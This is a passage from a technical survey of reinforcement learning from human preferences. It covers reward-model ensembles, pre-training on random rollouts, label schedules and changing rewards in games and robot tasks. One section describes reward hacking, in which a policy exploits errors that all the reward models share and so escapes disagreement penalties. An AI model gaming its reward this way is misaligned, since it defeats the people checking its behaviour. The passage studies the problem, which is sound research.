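| Nothing | 76.1% |
| Bonus for uncertainty about the reward | 75.5% |
| Bonus for uncertainty about the value | 74.3% |
| Bonus for uncertainty about the environment | 69.8% |
| Rule for choosing pairs | 69.3% |
| All four | 62.6% |

Removing the reward bonus lowered scores by only 0.6 points on average and raised them on four of the ten tasks. With five runs per task, such a small difference could easily be due to chance. UBP2 is therefore good evidence for planning under uncertainty, but weak evidence for rewarding disagreement between reward models.

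The rule for choosing pairs made a larger difference. It scores each pair by adding the mean of the models' probabilities $p_m$ to their standard deviation. Nabail and colleagues call this optimistic because it combines a high predicted preference with high uncertainty. Pair A scores 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74 and pair B scores 0.99 + 0.01 = 1.00, so this rule also selects the pair on which every model agrees. With three models, the highest possible score is 1.14, which occurs when two models give the first fragment a probability of 1 of winning and the third gives it a probability of 0.

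In the published algorithm, the score also depends on the order of the fragments. Pair B would have scored 0.01 if the program had drawn its fragments in the opposite order. This dependence has no obvious benefit, but the rule did better than disagreement and entropy sampling on the difficult tasks where the researchers compared them. On Door Open, agents trained with entropy sampling had an average success rate of 0.1%.

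UBP2 also ranks candidate pairs from its entire store of experience, which Hu and colleagues advise against. The two agents use old experience very differently, so the results don't directly contradict each other. They suggest that the best selection rule depends on the rest of the training method.

### Penalties, and errors that every model shares

A negative $\lambda$ makes the agent avoid behaviour on which the reward models disagree, which is meant to prevent reward hacking. A policy that is strongly optimized for predicted reward tends to find behaviour that a reward model misjudges. If the models are wrong in different ways, their disagreement reveals the error.

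Suppose three models predict rewards of 2, 2 and 2 for one action, and 0, 3 and 6 for another. The averages are 2 and 3, so an agent that maximises the average takes the second action. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average gives 2 and about 0.6, so the agent takes the first. Using the lowest prediction instead gives 2 and 0, so the agent again takes the first.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Overoptimisation means the learned reward keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. They measured quality with a separate reward model that stood in for human judgement. Both penalties reduced overoptimisation, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

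Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because some errors were common to all the models. When every model overrates the same behaviour, their scores are similar, so the penalty for disagreement is small even though the reward is too high. Ensembles worked better when the models were pre-trained separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training.

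Shared errors are likely in the loop for games and robots too. For example, three reward models trained on resamples of the 2018 human labels for Pong would all assign more reward to hitting the ball than to scoring. Resampling can show which conclusions depend on a few labels, but not a mistake that runs through the whole dataset.

Training several large networks takes a lot of compute, which encourages designs in which the models have even more in common. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) attaches several small reward networks to one frozen language model, and *AERO* (2026) also uses ensemble disagreement to choose what feedback to request. Networks that share a frozen language model probably share its blind spots. This matters more when disagreement serves as a penalty than when it is used to choose questions, because a poorly chosen question wastes one label, whereas an undetected error can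 shape the whole policy.

A penalty can also do harm by steering the agent away from good behaviour that happens to be unfamiliar. Nabail and colleagues reversed the sign of UBP2's uncertainty terms after training, so that the agent avoided uncertain plans:

| Task | Standard evaluation | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Faucet Open | 89.5% | 85.9% |
| Coffee Button | 86.2% | 51.0% |
| Drawer Open | 77.7% | 30.8% |
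| Sweep Into | 36.4% | 6.4% |

They suspect that the ensemble's uncertainty is useful for exploring but a poor guide to risk. The test is limited evidence about reward models because it penalised uncertainty about the environment and the value as well as the reward. It also made the agent plan its moves, while the standard evaluation used the learned policy. It applied the penalty only after training, whereas Coste and colleagues applied theirs while optimising against the reward models. The task matters too, because a robot arm that avoids every unfamiliar movement may never open the drawer, while a language model can usually give a familiar answer instead.

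## Pre-training the reward model on random rollouts

At the start of training, the policy needs rewards to learn from, but the reward model has random weights and no comparisons to fit. So before the policy began to learn, Christiano and colleagues collected some comparisons and, on Atari, also trained the reward model on them.

### How an untrained reward model can trap a policy

A reward model with random weights gives some observations higher rewards than others for reasons unrelated to the task, and a policy trained on those rewards learns to seek out those observations. The raw outputs are usually small, but Christiano and colleagues rescaled predicted rewards to a fixed standard deviation, which would make them as large as a trained model's.

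Such a model can be misleading. In the logged run of imitation's pendulum tutorial, the reward model ordered only 3 of 20 comparisons correctly in the first epoch (the first pass through the training comparisons). Its average loss was 3.79, while a model that gave every step the same reward would have had a loss of 0.693. A different random seed might have given 17 correct orderings at the start, but nobody can predict which seeds will do so.

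A bad start can do lasting harm because the policy may not unlearn it as the reward model improves. A new policy picks its actions almost at random, and its choices become less random with training. Suppose an untrained reward model for Pong happens to give higher rewards to images with the paddle at the top of the screen. The policy learns to keep the paddle there, and soon nearly every fragment shows the agent missing the ball. The labeller has no good play to prefer, so the reward model never learns to reward returning the ball, and by then the policy hardly tries other movements.

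Christiano and colleagues pre-trained the reward model to make this kind of irreversible mistake less likely.

### Comparisons first, policy training second

The procedure is simple:

1. Create the policy network with random weights and run it without training it.
2. Cut the rollouts into fragments and arrange them in pairs.
3. Collect a comparison for each pair.
4. Train the reward model on these comparisons for much longer than in a later round.
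5. Start training the policy on the reward model's predictions, and continue with the ordinary loop.

Step 4 takes longer because the reward model is starting from nothing. In later rounds it only has to adjust to some new labels.

| Version | First batch | Pre-training | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 500 comparisons | 200 epochs | Continuous, about one label per ten steps of play |
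| Ibarz and colleagues | 500 comparisons | 50,000 batches | 6,250 batches per round |
| imitation, default | 10% of the total | 200 times the usual number of epochs | The usual number |
| imitation, documentation example | 20 comparisons | 40 epochs | 10 epochs per pass |

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) pre-trained its Atari reward model for 200 epochs on 500 comparisons, or roughly 100,000 label presentations. At the usual rate, processing that many would have taken a million steps of play, and the policy would meanwhile have been learning from the reward model's early predictions. The paper describes no separate period of reward-model training for the simulated robots, although their first comparisons also came from an untrained policy.

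Ibarz and colleagues pre-trained the reward model for eight times as long as they trained it in a later round. The model processed each of the 500 labels about 1,600 times, in batches of 16 comparisons. This repetition makes memorisation a particular risk, so guards against overfitting matter most at this stage.

The imitation library's setting is `initial_epoch_multiplier`. Its default of 200 matches the 2017 figure if the reward model trains for one epoch on each later pass. The documentation's example uses ten epochs per pass and lowers the multiplier to 4. Keeping the default multiplier with ten epochs per pass would result in 2,000 epochs of pre-training.

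The pendulum tutorial trains the reward model for 12 epochs on the first pass and 3 on each later one. On the first pass, accuracy rose from 3 of the 20 comparisons to 17. On the second, 51 of the 71 comparisons were new, yet accuracy in the first epoch was already 84%, so the model had evidently learned something that applied to unfamiliar pairs. This was an easy test, though, because a program gave the labels and the policy had barely changed.

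### Has anyone tested the step by itself?

Christiano and colleagues tested six modifications of their algorithm, but none removed the pre-training. Ibarz and colleagues also report no run without it. The documentation for the imitation library gives the same reason for pre-training as the 2017 paper, to avoid irreversibly learning a bad policy, but reports no experiment. So the case for pre-training rests on a plausible argument and its use in successful systems.

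Some indirect evidence suggests that a reward model benefits from seeing poor behaviour. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) varied how long a policy for the HalfCheetah robot trained between batches of comparisons. With more training, the original policy did better and most of the comparisons showed good behaviour, but the resulting reward models were worse at training a new policy from scratch. The researchers suspect that these models had too few examples of the transition from poor to good behaviour, which a new policy has to go through.

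Random rollouts provide examples from the poor end of that range. But the experiment didn't vary them, and the effect wasn't clear in the small grid problems the same researchers tried.

### When random behaviour shows too little

Pre-training can only teach the reward model about things that happen in the rollouts. Imagine a game in which 1% of random clips contain a scoring event. The chance that exactly one clip in a pair contains it is

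$$2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0198$$

Of 500 pairs, about 10 will therefore contain one scoring clip and one in which nothing happens. Nearly all the rest will be ties between two uneventful clips. If the program holds out 37% of the data for validation, about six useful comparisons remain for training.

| Share of random clips with a scoring event | Pairs out of 500 with it in exactly one clip |
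|---|---|
| 10% | 90 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 |

At 0.1%, the first batch has a 37% chance of containing no such pair. Labelling mistakes make this worse. In the 1% case, a person who wrongly picks a winner in 5% of the empty pairs produces about 25 false preferences and 10 real ones.

Disagreement sampling doesn't solve the problem at this stage. If the program draws 5,000 candidate pairs and keeps 500, about 99 of the candidates will have the event in exactly one clip. But an untrained ensemble's disagreements are as arbitrary as its rewards, so they don't help the program find those pairs.

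Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye are real games of this kind. In both, Ibarz and colleagues' agent made no progress when it learned from comparisons alone, even with 6,800 labels. In Hero, which is also hard to explore, more labels didn't help unless the agent also had demonstrations. The researchers explain that random exploration covers few situations, so the clips lack variety and the labeller can't convey much. Better pre-training alone probably wouldn't have fixed this, because these games are very hard to explore even for an agent that receives the true score.

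Before choosing a starting method, it is probably worth labelling 50 random pairs and counting the ties. If almost all are ties, labelling a few hundred more from the same policy will mostly waste the labeller's time.

Simulated robots are easier in this respect because their true reward changes with every small movement, so a program can use it to pick the better of almost any two random clips. This may be much harder for a person watching two robots twitch on the floor.

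### Starting from demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues replaced the random policy with one that had already learned to imitate an expert game tester. Their preparation went as follows:

1. Train the policy on the demonstrations for 20,000 batches. The reward model is still untrained and outputs small random values, which the researchers treat as harmless noise at this stage.
2. Run this policy and collect 500 comparisons of its clips.
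3. Optionally, add automatic labels. Pair each of the 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations, and record the demonstration as better.
4. Train the reward model for 50,000 batches.
5. Train the policy on the demonstrations again, for 60,000 batches, now with meaningful rewards.

Step 3 turns 500 human answers into 1,500 training comparisons without extra labelling. It is especially useful when the agent's own clips are all empty, because the demonstrations contain the events that the agent hasn't reached.

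Demonstrations helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Hero and Q*bert. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, made a significant difference. The five Private Eye demonstrations last about 12 minutes in total.

The gains can't all come from better first comparisons, because the demonstrations also gave the policy a better start and stayed in its training data throughout. An extra loss term on that data kept pushing the policy towards the expert's actions, and when the researchers gradually removed it, performance fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

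Adding the automatic labels changes only the reward model's training data, so it is a cleaner test of how the contents of the first batch affect results. The labels improved results in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. In Private Eye, training on comparisons without the automatic labels gave much worse results than pure imitation.

| Game | Expert's average score | Agent with demonstrations and true reward | Agent with demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels |
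|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 42,500 | 52,000 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 106,000 | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 4,640 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 38 | 310 | 85 |

The agent still fell far short of the expert in Montezuma's Revenge, but it had made no progress at all without demonstrations.

An automatic label assumes that the expert's clip is better, which isn't always true. The best strategy in Breakout is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball around behind it. The expert never did this, and the automatic labels lowered the agent's performance. In Enduro the demonstrations themselves were harmful, because the agents could easily outplay the expert.

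The method can also be fragile. The researchers blacked out the score in both the demonstrations and the agent's screen, but once they accidentally did so in slightly different positions, and the agent's score fell to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations. The method also needs someone who can perform the task, which comparisons were meant to avoid.

### Exploring before the first comparison

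Lee and colleagues designed PEBBLE for cases without demonstrations. They argue that a random policy visits too few states and behaves incoherently, which makes it hard for people to judge. Their agent therefore spends its first 10,000 steps learning to visit new states before anyone labels a clip.

The aim is to make the distribution of visited states as spread out as possible, which means maximising its entropy:

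$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(s)]$$

Here $p(s)$ is the density of visits around state $s$. Nobody can calculate this directly for a robot, but the distances between visited states give an estimate. If the $k$-th nearest neighbour of a state is at distance $d$, and states have $q$ dimensions, the density is roughly proportional to $1/d^q$. So $-\log p(s)$ equals $q \log d$ plus a constant. Dropping the constants gives the exploration reward

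$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{(k)} \rVert$$

where $s_t^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s_t$ among all the states in the agent's store of experience. A state whose neighbour is 0.1 away earns −2.3, and one whose neighbour is 2 away earns +0.7. As the agent returns to the same area, the neighbours get closer and the reward falls, so it has to move on. The program also divides the reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation.

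Lee and colleagues added the exploration phase to their updated version of the 2017 method to check whether it was useful outside PEBBLE. Performance improved on the Quadruped and Walker robots, but they report no such gain on Cheetah, the third robot in that comparison. Within PEBBLE, they tested adding exploration to relabelling on Quadruped with 1,400 comparisons. The agent learned faster and ended with a higher score.

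Lee and colleagues attribute the benefit to the more varied clips, which they think make the reward easier to learn from. But exploration also gives the policy practice at moving before the task begins, and PEBBLE can reuse the experience later. The experiments don't measure these benefits separately.

They also used robots whose state is a short list of positions and speeds. In an Atari game, every flickering pixel would change the distance between two screens, so this formula would probably need a better measure of how different two situations are. A new state may also be irrelevant to the task, as when a robot finds another way to fall over.

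### The drop when exploration ends

Exploration only postpones the original problem. When the exploration phase ends, the policy can move around competently, but it now has to learn from a reward model trained on very few labels. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *RIME* that performance dropped sharply at this point, especially when some of the labels were wrong. PEBBLE keeps the policy learned during exploration but resets the network that estimates future rewards. That network then learns from a poor reward model, and training the policy on its estimates can erase what the policy learned while exploring.

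They remedy this by training the reward model during exploration, with the exploration reward as its target. They first shift and scale that reward to lie between −1 and 1, the range of the reward model's output. When comparisons begin, the policy, the value estimates and the reward model are consistent with one another, and the comparisons gradually change what the reward model scores highly.

This is the closest available test of reward-model pre-training as a separate step, although it uses no comparisons. RIME also filters the labels, discarding those that conflict strongly with the reward model's prediction and reversing those that conflict most. The table shows the effect of pre-training with and without the filter. Results are returns for Walker and success rates for Button Press.

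| Task and share of wrong labels | Neither | Pre-training only | Filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 10% | 749 | 821 | 688 | 909 |
| Walker, 30% | 431 | 483 | 457 | 741 |
| Button Press, 10% | 93.1% | 92.7% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Button Press, 30% | 22.0% | 25.8% | 64.7% | 80.0% |

Pre-training alone helped a little on Walker and hardly at all on Button Press. Even the Walker gain is uncertain, given five runs per setting and standard deviations of around 100 points. Pre-training helped much more when combined with the filter. This makes sense because the filter compares each label with the reward model's prediction, so with an untrained model it would discard labels more or less arbitrarily.

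Button Press had at least 10,000 comparisons and Walker had 500 or 1,000. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a good starting point matters most when labels are scarce.

### Assuming that random behaviour is bad

The 2017 method spends human labels on random behaviour. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody needs to watch this behaviour to guess that most of it is poor. Their method, SDP, works in two phases:

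1. Collect 50,000 steps from a random policy, label every step with the lowest possible reward, and train the reward model to predict that value.
2. Put the same steps in the agent's store of experience and train the agent briefly, so that its behaviour changes. Take the first comparisons from the new behaviour.

The second phase keeps the labeller from spending time on clips that the reward model already scores as bad. The fixed label may also give the reward a reference point, which comparisons alone can't supply.

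Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four comparison-based algorithms, including PEBBLE, on nine robot tasks. SDP significantly improved learning in 23 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and never made it significantly worse. They also tested SDP with 16 people, most of whom had some background in AI. With only 40 or 48 comparisons per run, it did significantly better than PEBBLE on both simple balancing tasks, either in final performance or in speed of learning.

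In tests on the Walker robot that used numerical ratings instead of comparisons, either phase alone did worse than the two together, so pre-training the reward model doesn't fully explain the gains. The amount of random data also mattered, with 5,000 steps giving the worst results and 15,000 doing about as well as 50,000.

SDP should suit tasks in which a random policy almost never does anything right. But it gives every random step the same label, including the rare steps in which the agent scores. In the invented game above, the 1% of clips with a scoring event would start out labeled worthless, and later comparisons would have to correct this. SDP also can't help the agent find those events.

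### Reusing earlier tasks and other models

The poor behaviour can also come from a different task. In three further experiments, Muslimani and Taylor used data from another task for the same robot, such as standing for a robot that had to learn to walk, or opening a drawer for one that had to open a door. The data came from partly trained policies that scored 15% to 20% as high as fully trained ones. SDP worked about as well with this data as with data from the target task.

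This carries over experience rather than a reward model. Muslimani and Taylor also cite a 2023 meta-learning method by Hejna and Sadigh, in which a model trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples.

Another possibility is to reuse only the layers that process images. Ibarz and colleagues built part of a network trained on small photographs into their Atari reward model, which then needed slightly fewer labels on a few games. When they instead copied layers from the policy to the reward model, training became unstable.

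Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, could in principle supply the first labels if they are good enough at the task. Such a model would judge a picture of the robot against a written goal before a person had compared anything. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) deals with cases in which a vision-language model is the reward model and its initial rewards are too poor for the agent to solve the task. The paper's remedy is to train the model on preferences first, with the usual Bradley–Terry formula and an update after each rollout, and then to apply its main fine-tuning method.

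The preference phase came first and prepared the vision-language model well without needing true rewards. Later fine-tuning added less than in the paper's other experiments. The paper attributes this to the longer preference phase, which had already produced a more capable model.

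## Spending more of the labels early

The first batch of comparisons uses part of the labelling budget before the policy has learned anything. The rest has to be spread over training, and there are good reasons both to use more of it early and to hold some back.

The policy trains on the reward model's predictions from the first step, so an early label can improve more of the run than a late one. A label that arrives at step 40 million of a 50-million-step run can only improve the last fifth. But the labeller can only judge what the agent has already done. In Breakout, a new agent mostly misses the ball, so the labeller can't reward tunnelling behind the wall in early clips. If the label budget runs out before the agent starts tunnelling, the reward model's predictions for tunnelling will be extrapolated from clips of other behaviour.

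As a compromise, Christiano and colleagues collected a large first batch of labels on random rollouts, then requested labels at a declining rate for the rest of training. The first batch was 175 of 700 comparisons (25%) on the simulated robots and 500 of 5,500 (about 9%) on Atari.

Late comparisons may also be less informative. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023), a mainly theoretical paper, points out that two trajectories from the same policy become more alike as the policy gets less random. It recommends pairing a trajectory from the latest policy with one from an older policy.

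### How the rate declines

After $T$ steps of training, the labelling rate, as a fraction of its starting value, is

$$\text{MuJoCo: } \frac{2\text{ million}}{T + 2\text{ million}} \qquad\qquad \text{Atari: } \frac{5\text{ million}}{T + 5\text{ million}}$$

The constant is the number of steps after which the rate has halved from its starting value. Christiano and colleagues summarise the rule as half as many labels per step after twice as many steps, but this is accurate only when $T$ is much larger than the constant. On Atari, the rate falls from a half to a third of its starting value between 5 and 10 million steps, and from a sixth to an eleventh between 25 and 50 million.

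The 2017 Atari runs lowered the labeling rate every 5 million steps instead of continuously. If each stretch used the formula's value at its start, the rates were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10 times the initial rate. Of the 5,000 labels that followed the first batch, about 1,710 would then fall in the first stretch, 850 in the second and 170 in the last.

This makes the labeller's work very uneven. A run took about a day, so each stretch lasted about 2.4 hours. At three to five seconds per answer, 1,710 labels take between 1.4 and 2.4 hours, so one person would spend most of the first stretch labelling. The last stretch would need less than 15 minutes of labelling. The human-labelled runs followed the schedule only approximately.

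### Half the labels in the first fifth of training

Ibarz and colleagues used the same Atari formula, with 500 labels at the start and 6,300 during 50 million steps. Adding up the declining rate gives a logarithm, so the number of labels collected by step $T$ is

$$500 + 6{,}300 \times \frac{\ln(1 + T/5\text{ million})}{\ln 11}$$

At 10 million steps the fraction is $\ln 3/\ln 11 = 0.458$, which gives 2,886 labels. Adding the first batch of 500 brings the total to 3,386 of 6,800, just under half.

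| Stage | New labels | Share of the total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main training | 500 | 7% |
| 0 to 10 million steps | 2,886 | 50% |
| 10 to 20 million | 1,342 | 70% |
| 20 to 30 million | 884 | 83% |
| 30 to 40 million | 660 | 92% |
| 40 to 50 million | 527 | 100% |

With the same first batch and a constant rate afterwards, only 26% of the labels would have arrived by 10 million steps.

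Training ran in 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, so the schedule works out to about 52 labels in the first round and 5 in the last. People labelled the clips from about twelve rounds at a time. At 750 labels an hour, their first session would have taken about 45 minutes and their last less than five.

### The milder schedule in the imitation library

The imitation library calls its default schedule "hyperbolic". Its formula is $1/(1+t)$, where $t$ is the fraction of training completed, from 0 to 1. The numbers in the pendulum tutorial's log, for 200 comparisons and five iterations, come from this calculation:

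1. Set aside 10% of the comparisons, which is 20, for the first batch. This leaves 180.
2. Evaluate the formula at five evenly spaced values of $t$: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The results are 1, 0.8, 0.667, 0.571 and 0.5, which add up to 3.538.
3. Divide the 180 comparisons in those proportions. This gives 50.9, 40.7, 33.9, 29.1 and 25.4.
4. Round to whole numbers that still add up to 180: 51, 41, 34, 29 and 25.

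The rate only halves by the end of training, while under the Atari formula it falls to an eleventh of its starting value. For a 50-million-step run, the Atari formula in terms of $t$ is $1/(1+10t)$. The library accepts any function of $t$ as a schedule, so a user can supply this formula directly.

| Schedule | First batch | Later passes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 20 | 36, 36, 36, 36, 36 |
| Hyperbolic, the default | 20 | 51, 41, 34, 29, 25 |
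| Inverse quadratic, $1/(1+t^2)$ | 20 | 46, 44, 37, 30, 23 |
| Atari formula, $1/(1+10t)$ | 20 | 108, 31, 18, 13, 10 |

The default schedule is closer to a constant one than to the schedule used on Atari. With many iterations, it places about 34% of the labels in the first fifth of training, compared with 28% for a constant schedule with the same first batch. Reproducing the 2017 experiments requires changing the schedule and, for the robot tasks, raising the initial share of labels to 0.25.

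### Dropping the oldest labels

As the labeling rate declines, new labels make up a smaller and smaller share of the dataset. The 2017 Atari runs counteracted this by keeping only the latest 3,000 labels in a buffer. In a run with 5,500 labels in total, the buffer fills at roughly 10 million steps, when 2,500 labels have been added to the first 500, which came from random rollouts. Each new label then replaces the oldest one. The last of the first 500 is gone by about 14 million steps, so the reward model trains without them for the remaining 36 million. This probably matters little for the policy being trained, which has long stopped behaving randomly, but it could matter if someone reuses the finished reward model to train a new policy from scratch.

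The buffer gives new labels less of an advantage than its size suggests. At the end of training, each label in the buffer makes up 1/3,000 of the data instead of 1/5,500, so its weight is slightly less than doubled. Labels also arrive slowly late in the run, so about half of the buffer's final contents date from before step 20 million.

Ibarz and colleagues kept every label. The imitation library also keeps them all by default, although the user can set a limit. Neither Atari paper reports a test of the buffer, so it isn't clear whether dropping old labels helps.

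### How much the total matters

Ibarz and colleagues compared budgets of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. For the three smaller budgets, they reduced the first batch in proportion, to 250, 125 and 83 labels, so the schedule was the same for every budget. The table shows the scores of agents trained without demonstrations on the two largest budgets.

| Game | 3,400 labels | 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|
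| Beamrider | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,000 |

Doubling the labels made a large difference only in Breakout, where the score varies a lot between runs because it depends on whether the agent discovers tunnelling. In Beamrider and Q*bert the agent scored lower with more labels, but with three runs per setting that could be chance.

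More labels helped more reliably when the agent also had demonstrations. For agents with demonstrations, scores rose with the label budget in Beamrider and in the four games where demonstrations helped most. In Pong, the agent needed very few synthetic labels, but it scored significantly higher with the full budget of human labels than with half of it. That comparison rests on only one run at each budget.

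These experiments show how many labels a task needs, but not when to collect them. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the paper that introduced RUNE, instead reduced the label budget by ending label collection earlier. Its smaller budgets therefore have fewer labels and no late ones, so the effects of number and timing can't be separated.

### Little evidence that frontloading helps

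Few experiments have tested whether frontloading labels helps. Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. both used a labelling rate that declined over training, but neither reports a run with a constant rate for comparison.

The most direct test is in the *B-Pref* benchmark, where Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE with an error-free synthetic labeller on three schedules with the same total number of comparisons. The uniform schedule requested the same number each time, the decreasing one started with twice as many, and the increasing one started with half as many. Over ten runs each, neither the decreasing nor the increasing schedule brought a big gain in most environments, and the researchers describe both as less effective than the uniform one.

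PEBBLE probably needs frontloading less than most methods. Its policy explores before the first comparison, and it relabels old experience whenever the reward model changes, so early mistakes in the reward do less lasting damage. The experiment also changed the size of the first batch and the later labeling rate together. Either a large first batch or a declining rate might be useful without the other.

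There is another complication. PEBBLE chooses its pairs from stored experience, and *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) points out that a constant labelling rate then favours early behaviour, because old trajectories have had more chances to be picked. The effect is large. Suppose a program draws fragments at random from everything the agent has done so far. When a fraction $t$ of the labelling period has passed, the chance that a fragment comes from the first fifth is 1 up to $t = 0.2$ and $0.2/t$ after that. The average over the whole period is

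$$0.2 + 0.2\ln 5 = 0.52$$

So about half the fragments would show behaviour from the first fifth, even though the labels arrive at a steady rate. The share is about the same in the Atari schedule of Ibarz and colleagues, which took its clips from current behaviour. PEBBLE's uniform schedule may therefore already have been frontloaded in terms of the behaviour used to train the reward model.

The tree-structured paper corrects this bias by collecting more labels as training goes on, the reverse of the 2017 rule. It makes the size of each batch proportional to the number of new pairs that the latest trajectories make possible. Suppose the budget is 600 labels and training produces 200 trajectories, which allow 19,900 pairs. The first ten trajectories allow 45 pairs, so the first batch gets one label. The last ten add 1,945 pairs, so the final batch gets 59.

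The paper also has a small test with one human labeller, in a maze and a moon-landing game. The first runs used all the labels within 100 episodes. In the landing game, the agent learned to approach the ground at high speed, because the reward model gave high reward for being low, regardless of speed. Spreading the same number of labels over more episodes gave the labeller time to notice and correct this, and the agent learned to slow down before landing. With one labeller and one run of each version, the result is only suggestive, but it illustrates how later labels can correct mistakes in the reward model that show up during training.

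### Newer tests

Kharyal and colleagues used a declining feedback schedule for R4, their method of learning from ratings. They argue that early feedback limits the influence of the reward model's random starting weights, and that less frequent updates later give the agent time to adapt to each new reward. They used a finer scale for the first 40 ratings than for later ones, because a single "bad" class would have included nearly all the early behaviour.

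In two of the three tasks tested, R4 did about as well with either the declining schedule or its special rule for choosing trajectories as it did with both. Using both brought a small but consistent improvement. When the researchers applied the declining schedule to the comparison methods, including PEBBLE, performance stayed the same or got worse. Their developers had settled on a uniform schedule, so the methods' other settings may suit it better. Even so, the result gives little reason to add frontloading to an existing method without testing it.

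A reward model that starts out well may need so few labels that almost any schedule will deliver them early enough. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) trained a reward model on ten running speeds for the Cheetah robot, then used comparisons to teach it an eleventh. The agent stopped improving after about 100 comparisons on each of three schedules, while PEBBLE's performance was still far lower with 1,000.

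### Asking only when an answer seems useful

A fixed schedule does not adjust to how training is going, whereas an adaptive rule determines at each point whether to request any labels. Lee and colleagues suggested learning the schedule during training but left this to future work.

One possibility is to ask when the best options are close. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, describes such a rule for a simple problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of options and receives a noisy numerical reward. Each comparison costs a fixed amount, $c$. In every round the agent does the following:

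1. Estimate the reward of every option, with some random variation to encourage exploration.
2. Find the two options with the highest estimates.
3. If the estimates differ by less than a threshold, pay $c$ for a comparison of the two and update the estimates.
4. Choose the option that now looks best.

The rule avoids requesting a comparison when one option is clearly ahead. But if two options are almost equal, choosing the wrong one makes little difference, and the agent could keep requesting comparisons it doesn't need. The threshold therefore has to depend on the cost of asking and on how much the agent already knows. Agnihotri leaves the threshold's formula open and presents the experiments, with ten options and 300 rounds, as preliminary. Applying the rule to a robot or a game would be harder, because the agent would have to estimate the long-term return of whole courses of action.

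The algorithms in the 2023 theoretical paper on randomization use uncertainty instead, requesting a comparison only when a measure similar to the variance of the predictions is high enough. This resembles disagreement sampling, except that the algorithms can also request no comparison.

*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces SPARQ, a method that queries a human when the agent's performance falls by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. A suggested setting for that number is one to two times the length of a typical episode. A waiting period after each query prevents a run of similar ones, and a fixed budget limits the total.

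SPARQ queries a person about which action to take, so it would need changes to request comparisons instead. It also measures progress by the agent's return or distance from a goal. In the comparison loop, the true return is hidden, and the predicted return can keep rising while the agent exploits an error in the reward model. A rule that waited for predicted progress to stall would then request no comparisons when they were most needed.

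## Training the policy on a reward that keeps changing

Every new batch of labels changes the reward model, so it also changes the reward the policy is trained to maximize. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the same action in the same situation earns the same reward on average throughout training. In this loop, the same movement may earn +1 before an update and −0.5 after it.

### What goes out of date

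Most reinforcement learning algorithms train a value function alongside the policy. After a reward update, the value function's estimates of future return still reflect the old rewards until it is trained further on the new ones.

Recorded rewards can also go out of date if the algorithm reuses old experience. An on-policy method learns only from the current policy's behaviour and discards each batch of steps after using it. An off-policy method keeps past steps in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly, including steps that much older policies took. It learns more from each step, but the buffer fills up with rewards from earlier versions of the reward model.

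A changing reward also makes exploration harder. If the reward changes late in training, a policy that nearly always picks the same action is unlikely to discover that another action is now better.

### Throwing old experience away

Christiano and colleagues used on-policy methods because similar ones had worked on other problems with changing rewards. They used A2C (advantage actor-critic) for Atari and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) for the robots. A2C ran 16 copies of the game, took five steps in each, and updated the policy on those 80 steps. The rewards it learned from were therefore never more than a few steps old, although its value function still had to adjust after each change in the reward. They report no comparison with an off-policy method.

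They kept the usual settings for both algorithms, except for TRPO's entropy bonus, an extra reward for staying unpredictable. TRPO limits how far the policy can move in one update, and normally relies on this limit to keep the agent exploring for long enough. With a changing reward, that may not be enough. The bonus is a coefficient $\beta$ times the policy's entropy, which for a fixed list of actions is

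$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid o) \ln \pi(a \mid o)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ after observation $o$. With four equally likely actions, $H$ is 1.39. If the policy picks one action 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, $H$ is 0.17. The coefficient was 0.01 on Atari and on all the robots except Swimmer, where it was 0.001. At 0.01, the random policy receives about 0.012 more per step than the predictable one.

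Whether 0.012 is a lot depends on the size of the other rewards, which is one reason to normalise them. It is about a quarter of the Atari rewards' standard deviation of 0.05, but would be only about 1% of the standard deviation of 1 used for the robots. Christiano and colleagues note that they could have adjusted the learning rate and the entropy bonus instead, but rescaling the rewards let them keep the settings that already worked with the true Atari score.

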